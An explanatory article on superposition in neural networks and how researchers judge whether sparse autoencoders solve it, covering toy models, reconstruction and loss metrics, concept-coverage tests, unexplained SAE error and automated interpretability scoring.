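# How to judge whether superposition has been solved in practice

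## What superposition is and what solving it would mean

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French or a picture containing a dog's ear. Superposition is a topic in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the insides of trained networks to find out how they produce their outputs. Around 2022, many researchers in the field saw superposition as the obstacle most likely to stop them, because it means that single neurons, the obvious parts of a network to study, are the wrong ones. From 2023, they could try to overcome it with a tool called the sparse autoencoder. They have disagreed since then about how well the tool works, and part of the disagreement is about what "solved" means.

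### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer turns a token into a list of numbers called activations. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

Some neurons in image networks each stand for one feature, such as a curve, but this is less common in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

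So researchers look for features along directions other than the axes. On this view, called the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own arrow, and the activation vector is the sum of the arrows of the features present, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. To read a feature, researchers take the dot product of the activation vector and the feature's arrow (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results). There is no settled definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the paper from the AI company Anthropic that set the terms of the debate, considers three definitions and uses the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, while acknowledging that this is slightly circular.

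A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. A network that stores more than m features must let some of their directions overlap, so an active feature also produces a faint false reading, called interference, along other features' directions. If the network can tolerate a little interference, it can use nearly perpendicular directions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes whether a layer represents a feature from whether a linear readout can recover it, and finds that a layer can hold an exponential number of features by either standard.

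Polysemantic neurons are expected under superposition, but they do not prove it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a simple counterexample. If two features lie on perpendicular arrows and both arrows are turned by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, yet the arrows do not overlap and turning them back recovers everything. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) calls superposition one hypothesised cause of polysemantic neurons. The evidence for superposition in large language models is still indirect. It rests partly on counting, since these models hold facts about little-known people, and Elhage and colleagues presume that there are more such people than neurons.

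### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues showed superposition directly in very small networks. They invented the inputs, so they knew the features in advance. Each input x is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise random between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses x into a shorter list, h = Wx. The network then reconstructs x approximately as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a bias, a constant learned for each feature, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction, with more weight on the more important features.

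When a network has two dimensions for five features, how many it represents depends on their sparsity, S. If the features are present nearly all the time, the network represents the two most important ones on separate axes and drops the other three. At S = 0.8 it represents four, as two pairs of arrows pointing in opposite directions. At S = 0.9 it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Its five features, labelled A to E in order, are arrows of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. The dot product of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for features two steps apart. The table gives the reading on each arrow before and after adding a bias of −0.31 and applying a ReLU.

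| Active features (strength 1) | Raw reading on A, B, C, D, E | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1.00, 1.00, 0, 0, 0 |
| B and E | 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50, 0.19 | 0.31, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the scheme works. The ReLU removes the negative readings and the bias lowers the two small positive ones to zero, leaving only A. But the bias also lowers A's reading from 1 to 0.69, and a feature with a strength below 0.31 would disappear. Longer arrows partly fix this. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a feature at full strength reads 1 again. The trained toy networks do the same thing, using a slight negative bias and longer arrows to compensate.

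When B and E, the two neighbours of A, are on and A is off, each adds 0.31 to A's reading. The bias removes only half of that total, so A appears to be present. B and E appear absent, because each lowers the other's reading by 0.81. The arrows for B and E add up to an arrow of length 0.62 along A, which is exactly what A alone would produce at strength 0.62. No decoder can tell the two cases apart from the activations; it can only choose the likelier one. Of the ten possible pairs, the five pairs of neighbours are recovered correctly and the other five fail in this way.

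### Why sparsity makes the bargain pay

How well the pentagon works depends on how often features occur together. Suppose that each of the five features is either on or off, independently of the others, and is on for 5% of inputs. No feature is active on 77.4% of inputs, exactly one is active on 20.4%, and two or more are active on 2.3%. The pentagon can make errors only on that last 2.3%, and not on all of those inputs. A network that gave A and B an axis each and dropped the rest would make an error whenever C, D or E was on, which is 14.3% of the time. If each feature were on for 50% of inputs instead, two or more would be active on 81% of inputs, and the pentagon would be a poor scheme.

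The general argument in *Toy Models* has the same shape. For a network without a ReLU, the loss comes down to two sums:

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the vector for feature i, Iᵢ is its importance, and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second grows with every overlap, and because overlaps are squared, a negative overlap increases it as much as a positive one. Under these two terms, the network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

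Adding a ReLU changes how much interference contributes to the loss. The total loss can be written as a sum of terms Lₖ, where k is the number of features active at once out of n, and each term has weight (1 − S)ᵏSⁿ⁻ᵏ. As S approaches 1, only the terms for zero and one active feature matter. When one feature is active, negative interference adds no loss because the ReLU sets it to zero. A negative bias makes small positive interference negative, so the ReLU removes that too. The remaining interference comes from several features being active at once, which sparsity makes rare.

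The nonlinear step is essential. Shi and colleagues study the smallest possible case, two on-off features that point in opposite directions along one line. As the features get rarer, a ReLU decoder explains nearly all of the variance of both, while the best linear decoder explains half, however rare they are. A poor linear readout is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

### The definition of 2022

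Elhage and colleagues defined a "solution to superposition" as any method that provides "the ability to enumerate over features" or, equivalently, to unfold the activations. Enumerating over features means listing every feature the model has. Unfolding converts the compressed activation vector into the longer one that a larger network would have, with a neuron for each feature and no interference. In the pentagon example, unfolding turns two numbers back into five.

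The two abilities are equivalent because each makes the other possible. Given the complete list of directions, one can unfold the activations using compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that recovers a long, mostly zero vector from a short summary of it. This recovery succeeds with high probability, but not always, as B and E show. Given the unfolded activations, one can list the features by listing the neurons.

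They argued that several other goals are either equivalent to solving superposition in this sense or impossible without it, though they did not say which goals were which. One is to break the space of activations into components that a person can understand independently, much as a programmer breaks a computer's memory into variables. Another is to describe a given activation in terms of pure features, such as describing an image network's response to a dog's head as a floppy ear, short golden fur and a snout. A third is circuit analysis, which traces a computation through the weights and requires understanding what each weight connects. Even crude methods depend on solving superposition. For example, a researcher worried about deception might check whether a new activation points in a similar direction to activations from known deceptive examples, but this can mislead because unrelated features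 also overlap under superposition.

They wanted all this for safety reasons. They hoped to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive, and to be protected against dangers nobody had thought to look for. A complete list of features might make this possible because it would support claims that no feature in the model does a given thing, which a sample cannot. A footnote narrows the goal to showing that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, since any model that represents the world will also represent bad behaviour. Showing this requires both the complete list and an account of how the model uses the features on it.

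### Three routes

*Toy Models* describes three ways to solve superposition. One is to train models that have no superposition. This is easy in the toy networks, where a penalty on the activations removes superposition but raises the loss. In a real model, the drop in performance could be large, because superposition lets a network perform like a considerably bigger one.

The second route leaves the model unchanged, so performance doesn't suffer, and looks afterwards for its dictionary, a list of more directions than the model has dimensions. But nobody knows how many directions to look for, and Elhage and colleagues expected the factorisation to be an engineering problem on a scale that AI laboratories had no experience with. The third route combines the two by training a model with somewhat less superposition and then decoding what remains. Some reduction should do almost no harm to performance,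 because training settles at the amount of superposition where a small change either way barely affects the loss.

A year later many of the same researchers had given up on the first route. Bricken and colleagues had trained networks in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explained this with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for one kind, the network predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two kinds, the network always guesses between two, for a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Since language models train on this sort of loss, they concluded that no change of architecture would produce a language model whose neurons all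 have single meanings, which left the search for a dictionary as the remaining route.

### The sparse autoencoder

The standard algorithms for dictionary learning overfitted, and Bricken and colleagues turned to a weaker method, the sparse autoencoder or SAE. It is a small network with a single hidden layer, normally much wider than the activation vector x that it reads. Its encoder computes

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + a)

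and its decoder rebuilds the activation vector as

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices; a and c are biases. Each entry of f is the activity of one latent, which is the name for a single unit of the SAE. The matching column of D, an arrow of length 1, is that latent's direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. Whether a latent matches a real feature of the model is the thing to find out, and so the two words need to stay apart. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to reduce

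‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

averaged over a very large collection of activations. The first part penalises bad reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for all latent activity at a price λ. Without that charge the problem has no useful answer, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can rebuild the same vector in endless ways. With it, the SAE has to make do with few latents at a time. The usual measure of success in this is L0, the average number of latents active on one token. Training cannot reduce L0 by small steps, since a count jumps, so the L1 penalty stands in for it.

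The encoder applies a dot product, a threshold, and a ReLU, as the readout in the pentagon does. Bricken and colleagues saw this simplicity as an advantage because a more powerful algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot read, whereas an SAE resembles the model's own layers. SAEs can also handle large amounts of data. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer language model, learning dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

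### No answer key

A low training loss does not show that the SAE has found the right answer. Suppose it has the five correct directions of the pentagon, and B and E are active in the input. It can rebuild the vector perfectly from B and E, with an L1 penalty of 2, or from A alone, with a penalty of 0.62. The objective therefore favours A, even though A is not active. A perfect reconstruction is also possible with a feature missing. If A is active but absent from the dictionary, B and E at strength 1.62 each reproduce the vector exactly, and the only hint that A is missing is the extra latent activity.

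These mistakes are easy to spot in the pentagon because its features are specified in advance, but nobody has a list of the features in a real language model. Elhage and colleagues identified this lack of ground truth as the reason superposition is hard to study in real models, and some researchers doubt that a single true list exists. Bricken and colleagues reported that they had found no satisfactory, easily measured number that would show whether an SAE was working. One candidate was the total information needed to describe the data using the SAE, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, and it could favour dictionaries with hundreds of latents active at once. The team instead read through latents by eye, counted how many were alive and how often they fired, checked the reconstruction error, and tested on toy models where they knew the true features.

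### Five claims

Without an answer key, researchers have measured what they could, and "solved" has come to cover at least five different claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | Part of the 2022 definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | No feature of the model is missing from the dictionary | Yes |
| Legibility | A person can explain what each latent responds to | No |
| Correctness | The latents are the model's own features | Yes |
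| Usefulness | Latents do a practical job better than other tools | No |
| Computation | The latents explain how the model produces its outputs | No |

The 2022 definition requires a list of all the features, so the list must have both coverage, meaning that no feature is missing, and correctness, meaning that everything on it is a feature of the model. Unfolding also needs both. If a direction is missing, its activity shifts onto its neighbours, as B and E took over for A, and a false direction adds a neuron that the imagined larger network does not have. Legibility is hoped for, but it is not part of the definition. Elhage and colleagues declined to define features as concepts that humans understand, because a program such as AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that no one has yet understood. They list circuit analysis among the things that a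 solution makes possible, so explaining the model's computation comes after solving superposition. They never compare a solution with rival tools.

By 2023 the working standard had shifted. Bricken and colleagues called a decomposition useful if people can interpret when each feature is active and how it affects later layers, and if the features explain "a significant portion" of what the layer does. These conditions correspond to legibility, part of computation, and partial coverage. They said they were agnostic about correctness, that is, whether features are what models consist of or only a convenient description after the fact. But they thought that finding similar features in separately trained models was evidence that models do consist of features.

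It matters which claim people have in mind, because none of them implies the others. A dictionary can achieve coverage just by listing too much. For the pentagon, a dictionary with one arrow for every degree of the circle contains A to E, but it also contains 355 arrows that are not features. Most of those respond to blends that nobody could sensibly name, and they don't make any task easier or any output clearer.

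An SAE's latents can all be correct but incomplete. An SAE that found A, B and C exactly would still miss two features. A correct latent may also be hard to interpret, as the AlphaFold case shows. And a correct direction shows only where the model stores a property, which later layers may make little use of. Someone who just wants to detect the property may do as well with a simple classifier trained on labelled examples.

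Legible latents are persuasive, which makes it risky to treat them as evidence of anything beyond their legibility. Text is full of patterns that carry over into a model's activations, and an SAE can pick up a pattern that the model doesn't use. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and tested for it separately, by setting a latent to zero and watching the predictions change. Shi and colleagues report a starker warning from work by Korznikov and colleagues, which found that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Clear explanations of a few thousand latents also don't show how many features are missing. A latent can also be clear without being useful. For example, one of the best-documented latents in *Towards Monosemanticity* responds to Arabic script, which a program can recognise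 from the character codes.

Finding one useful latent establishes even less about the other criteria. A latent that detects spam better than any rival method may still combine several features, have no clear description, belong to a dictionary whose other latents are useless, and have no effect on what the model writes.

Computation looks like the most demanding of the five, but it does not guarantee the others either. An account of one behaviour can correctly predict the effect of removing particular latents while the dictionary lacks most of what the layer stores. The account can depend on latents that no one can describe, and a simpler tool may already have done the practical job. Its latents can also be the wrong units. If two features always have the same effect on later layers, a single latent that merges them predicts the output as well as two would. Shi and colleagues similarly point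 out that a model's behaviour can stay the same when reconstructions replace its activations, even if the reconstructions do not reproduce the original computation.

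## Measuring how much of a model's activity is captured

Researchers can only test a dictionary's coverage indirectly, because finding its gaps would take a more complete dictionary. They measure how much of a layer's activity an SAE can rebuild and how well the model predicts text when it runs on the rebuilt activity. They also check whether particular concepts that the model represents have their own latents.

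### Variance explained and the sparsity curve

The simplest measure is the fraction of variance an SAE explains. Researchers average the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² between each activation vector x and the SAE's reconstruction x̂ over many tokens, then divide it by the average squared error of always guessing the mean activation vector. This gives the fraction of variance unexplained, and one minus that fraction is the variance explained. If guessing the mean gives an error of 100 and the SAE gives an error of 30, the SAE explains 70% of the variance.

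Common, strong features dominate the fraction of variance explained. A feature present on a fraction p of tokens, with strength s when present, contributes p(1 − p)s² to the variance along its direction. At equal strength, a feature present on one token in a hundred contributes about ten thousand times as much variance as one present on one token in a million. An SAE could therefore miss many rare features and still explain almost as much variance.

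Variance explained also means little without L0, since an SAE that is allowed to use as many latents at once as the layer has dimensions can reconstruct almost any activation. So researchers train several SAEs of the same size at different levels of sparsity and plot reconstruction error against L0. Error falls as L0 rises, and a training method counts as better if its curve lies below those of other methods.

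*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used such curves to support a change to the encoder. Its TopK SAE keeps the k most active latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. L0 is then k, and training doesn't need an L1 penalty, which would shrink all latent activity towards zero. With 32,768 latents, the TopK SAE reconstructed activations better than a ReLU SAE with the same L0. The curve is useful for comparisons like this, but it can't show how close either SAE is to a full list of features. An SAE with the better curve may also rank lower on other tests.

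### Loss recovered

The variance that an SAE misses may be partly useless to the model and partly vital. To test how much the missing variance matters, researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, and measure how much the model's loss rises. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better.

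A rise in loss is hard to judge by itself, so Bricken and colleagues put it on a scale. Setting the activations to zero, called zero ablation, scores 0, and leaving them untouched scores 1:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with SAE) / (ablated loss − original loss)

If a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 12.0 under zero ablation and 3.2 with the SAE in place, the SAE recovers (12.0 − 3.2) / (12.0 − 3.0) = 8.8 / 9.0, or about 98%, of the increase in loss caused by ablation.

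The score is close to 100% largely because the zero-ablation loss of 12.0 is so high. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of ln 50,000, about 10.8, so the ablated model does worse than blind guessing. A reconstruction so poor that the model could only guess tokens by how common they are, with a loss of perhaps 7.5, would still score 50%. If zero ablation had raised the loss only to 4.0, the original SAE would score 80% despite raising the loss by the same amount as before.

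The baseline loss depends on what researchers delete. SAEs for large models often read the residual stream, the running total of layer outputs that carries information to later layers. Zeroing it erases what the model has computed about the text up to that point. Bricken and colleagues zeroed only the 512-neuron layer of their one-layer model, so the rest of the model could still influence the output. Measured against that baseline, their main SAE, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. Neither figure is comparable with a score for an SAE that reads the residual stream.

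### The same gap in training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed expressing the increase in loss as an equivalent reduction in training compute. A language model's loss falls predictably as developers use more compute to train it, so one can look up how much compute would produce a given loss. In the example above, the SAE raises the loss by 0.2. If ten times as much training compute lowers the loss by 0.2, the model with the SAE in place is only as good as one trained with a tenth of the compute, even though the SAE scores 98% on the previous scale. If ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.4, the model with the SAE is as good as one trained with about a third of the compute.

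Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through the model. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss on the zero-ablation scale. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% as much compute.

The compute scale errs in the other direction, by overstating the damage. Late in training, developers use a great deal of compute for small improvements, so a small rise in loss is equivalent to a large drop in compute. Yet a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute would still be capable. The compute scale is still the better guide to coverage because it compares the damaged model with a weaker working model, whereas loss recovered compares it with a broken one.

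Both scales average over tokens, so they are insensitive to rare features. If a missing feature matters on one token in a million and its absence adds 5 units of loss each time, the average loss rises by 0.000005. People who wanted a complete list of features for safety reasons wanted to rule out such omissions, which no score based on average loss can do.

Bricken and colleagues wrote that the question they were "least able to answer" was how much of the layer their latents explain. They expected each further gain in loss recovered to take more and more features. They also described a stricter test, which replaces the activations with values predicted from written explanations of the latents, so that only the explained part counts. They estimated that a straightforward version of this test would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices for 100,000 latents and a single passage of 4,096 tokens.

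### Testing for named concepts

Another approach is to pick something the model has certainly learned and look for a latent that represents it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

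In the test, researchers gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five latents most active on its last token. A language model then wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it, and a person judged whether any of the explanations named the concept in the phrase as the main thing the latent responds to. An explanation that mentioned mid-century physicists such as Feynman would fail, while mid-century physicists, especially Feynman, would just pass.

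Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in their largest dictionary. They took this as a sign that the model contained many more features than they had found.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* then examined which concepts were missing, using 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. How often a concept appeared in the training text largely determined whether it had a latent. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of latents that ever become active. This threshold was similar across the four categories and changed with the size of the dictionary. In the 34-million dictionary, 65% of the latents were dead (they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens), which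 left about 12 million active. Its threshold was therefore a little below one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

This gives a rough estimate of what coverage requires. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, Templeton and colleagues expect to need about a billion live latents, some 80 times as many as their largest dictionary had. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a feature, the training data must grow in the same proportion. The rule comes from one model and from concepts with unambiguous one-word names, and the word counts behind it are approximate (the element lead, for instance, shares its spelling with a common verb). The SAEs' training text also closely resembled the model's own, so it is unclear whether a concept's frequency matters through the model's training or the SAE's.

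A missing latent also doesn't necessarily mean that the dictionary has a gap. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The model might likewise store a borough as a combination of more general features, in which case a dictionary without a latent for that borough isn't missing anything. A model that can name all the boroughs holds that information, but it may not have a separate direction for each one.

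### Whether larger dictionaries close the gap

Larger dictionaries do rebuild more. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 SAEs that gives the fraction of variance unexplained from the number of latents n and the number active k:

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. With 128 active latents, the formula gives about 28% unexplained for 1 million latents and 23% for 16 million. However many latents are added, the unexplained share stays above about 18%, the value of the second term. Raising k lowers this floor slowly, from about 20% with 32 active latents to about 18% with 128.

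Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a floor on the error, but including one made their curves fit much better. One explanation they offer is that activations contain something besides sparse features, such as unstructured noise, which no dictionary of reasonable size can capture. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error with the same number of active features (k).

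Since then, some work has aimed to cover more of each model. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs and related tools for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs for the residual stream, attention output and MLP output at every layer, with about 16,000 or 256,000 latents each. At four depths in each model, it also has residual-stream SAEs with up to about a million latents, trained to keep roughly 10, 50 or 150 active. The largest of these SAEs are much smaller than the 2024 dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4.

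*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) plots reconstruction quality against L0 instead of giving a single score. It also reports the rise in loss directly, which avoids the problem of the zero-ablation baseline. Wider dictionaries and higher L0 both improved reconstruction. The fraction of variance unexplained was similar for the residual stream and for the outputs of individual parts of a layer, but replacing the residual stream raised the loss more. The same share of missing variance can therefore do more damage in some places than in others. McDougall and colleagues say there is no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality, and they list as an open problem how much SAEs miss and how much that matters.

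### What the remainder contains

If the unexplained part consisted only of features that the SAE had not learned, larger dictionaries would eventually absorb it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested this on SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For about 247,000 tokens, it computed the error vector x − x̂, the part of the original activation x that the SAE failed to reconstruct. It then fitted a linear map on 150,000 of the tokens to predict the error from x, and checked the map on the rest.

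Linear prediction can help distinguish error caused by missing features from other error. When a missing feature is active, it adds its own vector to the error, in proportion to its strength, and a linear readout can estimate that strength from x. Error from missing features should therefore be mostly predictable, unlike error that depends in a complicated way on which latents fired.

The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. SAEs systematically make their reconstructions too short, but Engels and colleagues found that this accounted for only some of the predictable error. When they compared dictionaries of different sizes at the same L0, the predictable part shrank in the middle layers as the dictionary grew, while the unpredictable part remained a roughly constant share of the activations' variance. In the other layers they examined,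 the unpredictable part fell somewhat, though they had too few SAEs there to be sure. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

They then tested whether the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error differ in kind. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the unpredictable part left 59%. The latents from the predictable part also scored about five percentage points higher on automated ratings of how well explanations fit. These differences are small and come from a single starting SAE. They support the view that the unpredictable part holds fewer unlearned features, but not that it holds none.

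The unpredictable part also affects the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of the part. They also describe a dispute about how much damage SAE errors do for their size. Wes Gurnee had found that replacing activations with reconstructions raised the loss more than random changes of the same length did. Later work found that the difference disappeared if the random change pointed from one real activation towards another. This is a fairer comparison because changes in completely arbitrary directions rarely occur in a model.

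Attempts to shrink the unpredictable part had limited success. To test whether the encoder was picking the wrong latents from a good dictionary, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for a good combination of latents for each activation. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the unpredictable part barely changed. They could predict up to about 10% of the total error from the outputs of SAEs in earlier parts of the model. Allowing more latents to be active reduced the unpredictable part but made the representation less sparse.

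These results are consistent with the floor that Gao and colleagues found in a different model. At a fixed L0, a larger dictionary recovers features that a smaller one missed, but in the middle layers some of the unexplained activity has not shrunk at any dictionary size tried so far. Engels and colleagues extrapolate their curves and expect even some of the predictable error to remain in very large dictionaries. Nobody has established whether the remaining unexplained activity consists of features that aren't single directions, mistakes by the SAE, or something that shouldn't be called a feature.

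### A perfect score with no features

The floor can't hold for a dictionary of unlimited size. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one active latent, because it could have a latent for every possible activation vector. Reconstruction is therefore a flawed test, since this dictionary would have the lowest possible error and L0, but we would learn nothing from it about how the activations are built.

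The pentagon from the toy model shows this on a small scale. Suppose the SAE has the dictionary with one arrow for every degree of the circle and uses only the nearest arrow, at whatever length fits best. That arrow is never more than half a degree off, so the SAE explains over 99.99% of the variance with an L0 of 1, leaving at most sin²(0.5°), or 0.008%, unexplained.

But the SAE has not separated the features. When the neighbouring features A and B are both active, only one of its latents activates, and that latent's direction is halfway between theirs. The SAE would even pass a test for named concepts, since presenting A alone activates a latent in exactly A's direction.

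Real SAEs are nowhere near this extreme. Placing an arrow within 30 degrees of every direction in a 512-dimensional space, which would explain at least 75% of the variance, would take more than 10¹⁵⁰ arrows. But real activations occupy only a small part of the space, and an SAE can partly approximate such a dictionary by learning latents for common combinations of features. A larger dictionary also makes reconstruction easier at the same L0, because the choice of active latents can carry more information. Going from 1 million to 16 million latents adds about four bits for each active latent, or 128 bits when 32 are active. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare reconstruction error across dictionaries of different sizes. A larger dictionary may reduce error partly by finding more features and partly through this extra information, and the error alone doesn't show how much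 each contributes.

### Measuring superposition directly

All these measures show how much an SAE captures. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a way to use an SAE's latents to estimate how much superposition a layer contains, which would give some idea of how many features there are to find.

One way to measure superposition is to add up each latent's activity over many inputs and divide by the total activity of all latents, which gives each latent a share pᵢ. The entropy of these shares, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how evenly the activity is spread across latents. The effective number of features is F = eᴴ, and the amount of superposition is F/N, where N is the number of neurons. F is interpreted as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry the same features without interference, so a ratio above 1 means superposition.

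The pentagon, with N = 2, shows what the number does and doesn't depend on.

| Dictionary for the pentagon | Shares of activity | F | F/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five correct latents, equally active | 20% each | 5 | 2.5 |
| The five correct latents, one dominant | 60% for one, 10% for each of the others | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Each correct latent split into two | 10% each | 10 | 5 |
| One latent per degree, equally active | 0.28% each | 360 | 180 |

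The first row gives the right answer. In the second, all five features are still present, but F is only 3.4 because it gives rare or weak features less weight. F therefore can't replace a count of features, and many rare features would barely raise it. In the last two rows, the network is the same, but the estimate rises because the dictionary changed.

The measure therefore depends on the SAE having found the right latents, which a test of the SAE would have to establish. Features that the SAE misses add nothing to F, and features that it splits count more than once. Bereska and colleagues report that the estimate stabilizes as the dictionary grows if the sparsity penalty is suitable. This stability makes the estimate more useful for comparing networks under the same procedure, but doesn't show that it is correct.

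In toy models, where the true amount of superposition is known, their estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with it. They also applied the method to Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and found that superposition peaked in the early layers and then declined. There is no known true value for Pythia-70M, so the closest they come to checking this pattern is noting that it resembles the results of earlier studies of intrinsic dimensionality, which estimate how many dimensions a layer's activations actually occupy.

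## Scoring whether single features can be explained

The most direct way to test whether people can understand latents is to ask them. Bricken and colleagues gave an annotator a mixture of SAE latents and ordinary neurons from their one-layer model without revealing which were which. For each unit, the annotator read texts from across its range of activation strengths, tried to explain what the texts had in common, and rated the explanation on a scale up to 14. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not even guess at an explanation.

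Reading latents by hand is slow, and dictionaries soon had millions of them. Most later evidence about whether latents can be explained therefore comes from language models that both write the explanations and check them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in 2023, when they had GPT-4 explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. Researchers then applied it to SAEs and call the result an automated interpretability score.

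### How the procedure works

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version with four steps.

1. They run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each latent is active.
2. For each latent, they show a language model, the explainer, 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent was active. The active tokens are marked, with their strengths listed after the passage. The explainer writes a short description of the pattern.
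3. They give the description to a language model acting as judge, together with fresh passages. Some of these activate the latent and some don't, and the judge has to predict which.
4. They compare the predictions with the latent's real activity.

The estimated cost of describing a million latents with Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer was $200. Given one example description, roughly "feminine pronouns and nouns that indicate a woman", the judge identified the right passages 95% of the time. Given another, "proper and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", it was right 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

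A latent gets a high score only if it follows a pattern, the explainer finds that pattern, and the judge applies the description correctly. A low score might come from a failure at any of these steps, so it is weaker evidence than a high one.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The main variants differ in what the judge predicts. In simulation, the original method of Bills and colleagues, the judge predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. Simulation takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually simulate only a few passages per latent, including some chosen because they activate it most strongly.

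Paulo and colleagues argue that activation strength matters little. A typical latent is inactive on more than 99.99% of passages, so an explanation should mainly separate the passages that activate it from those that don't. They propose two tests that take less compute. In detection, the judge reads a whole passage and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the judge reads a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

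People rated, on a four-point scale, how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 passages. The table shows how closely each score agrees with those ratings, measured by rank correlation, and the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each with Llama 70B as the judge.

| Method | What the judge predicts | Cost | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Activation strength on each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
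| Detection | Whether a passage activates the latent | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the right tokens are marked | $676 | 0.69 |

An even cheaper method compares numerical summaries of the explanation and the passages. It costs about $50 per 100,000 latents, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with the human ratings.

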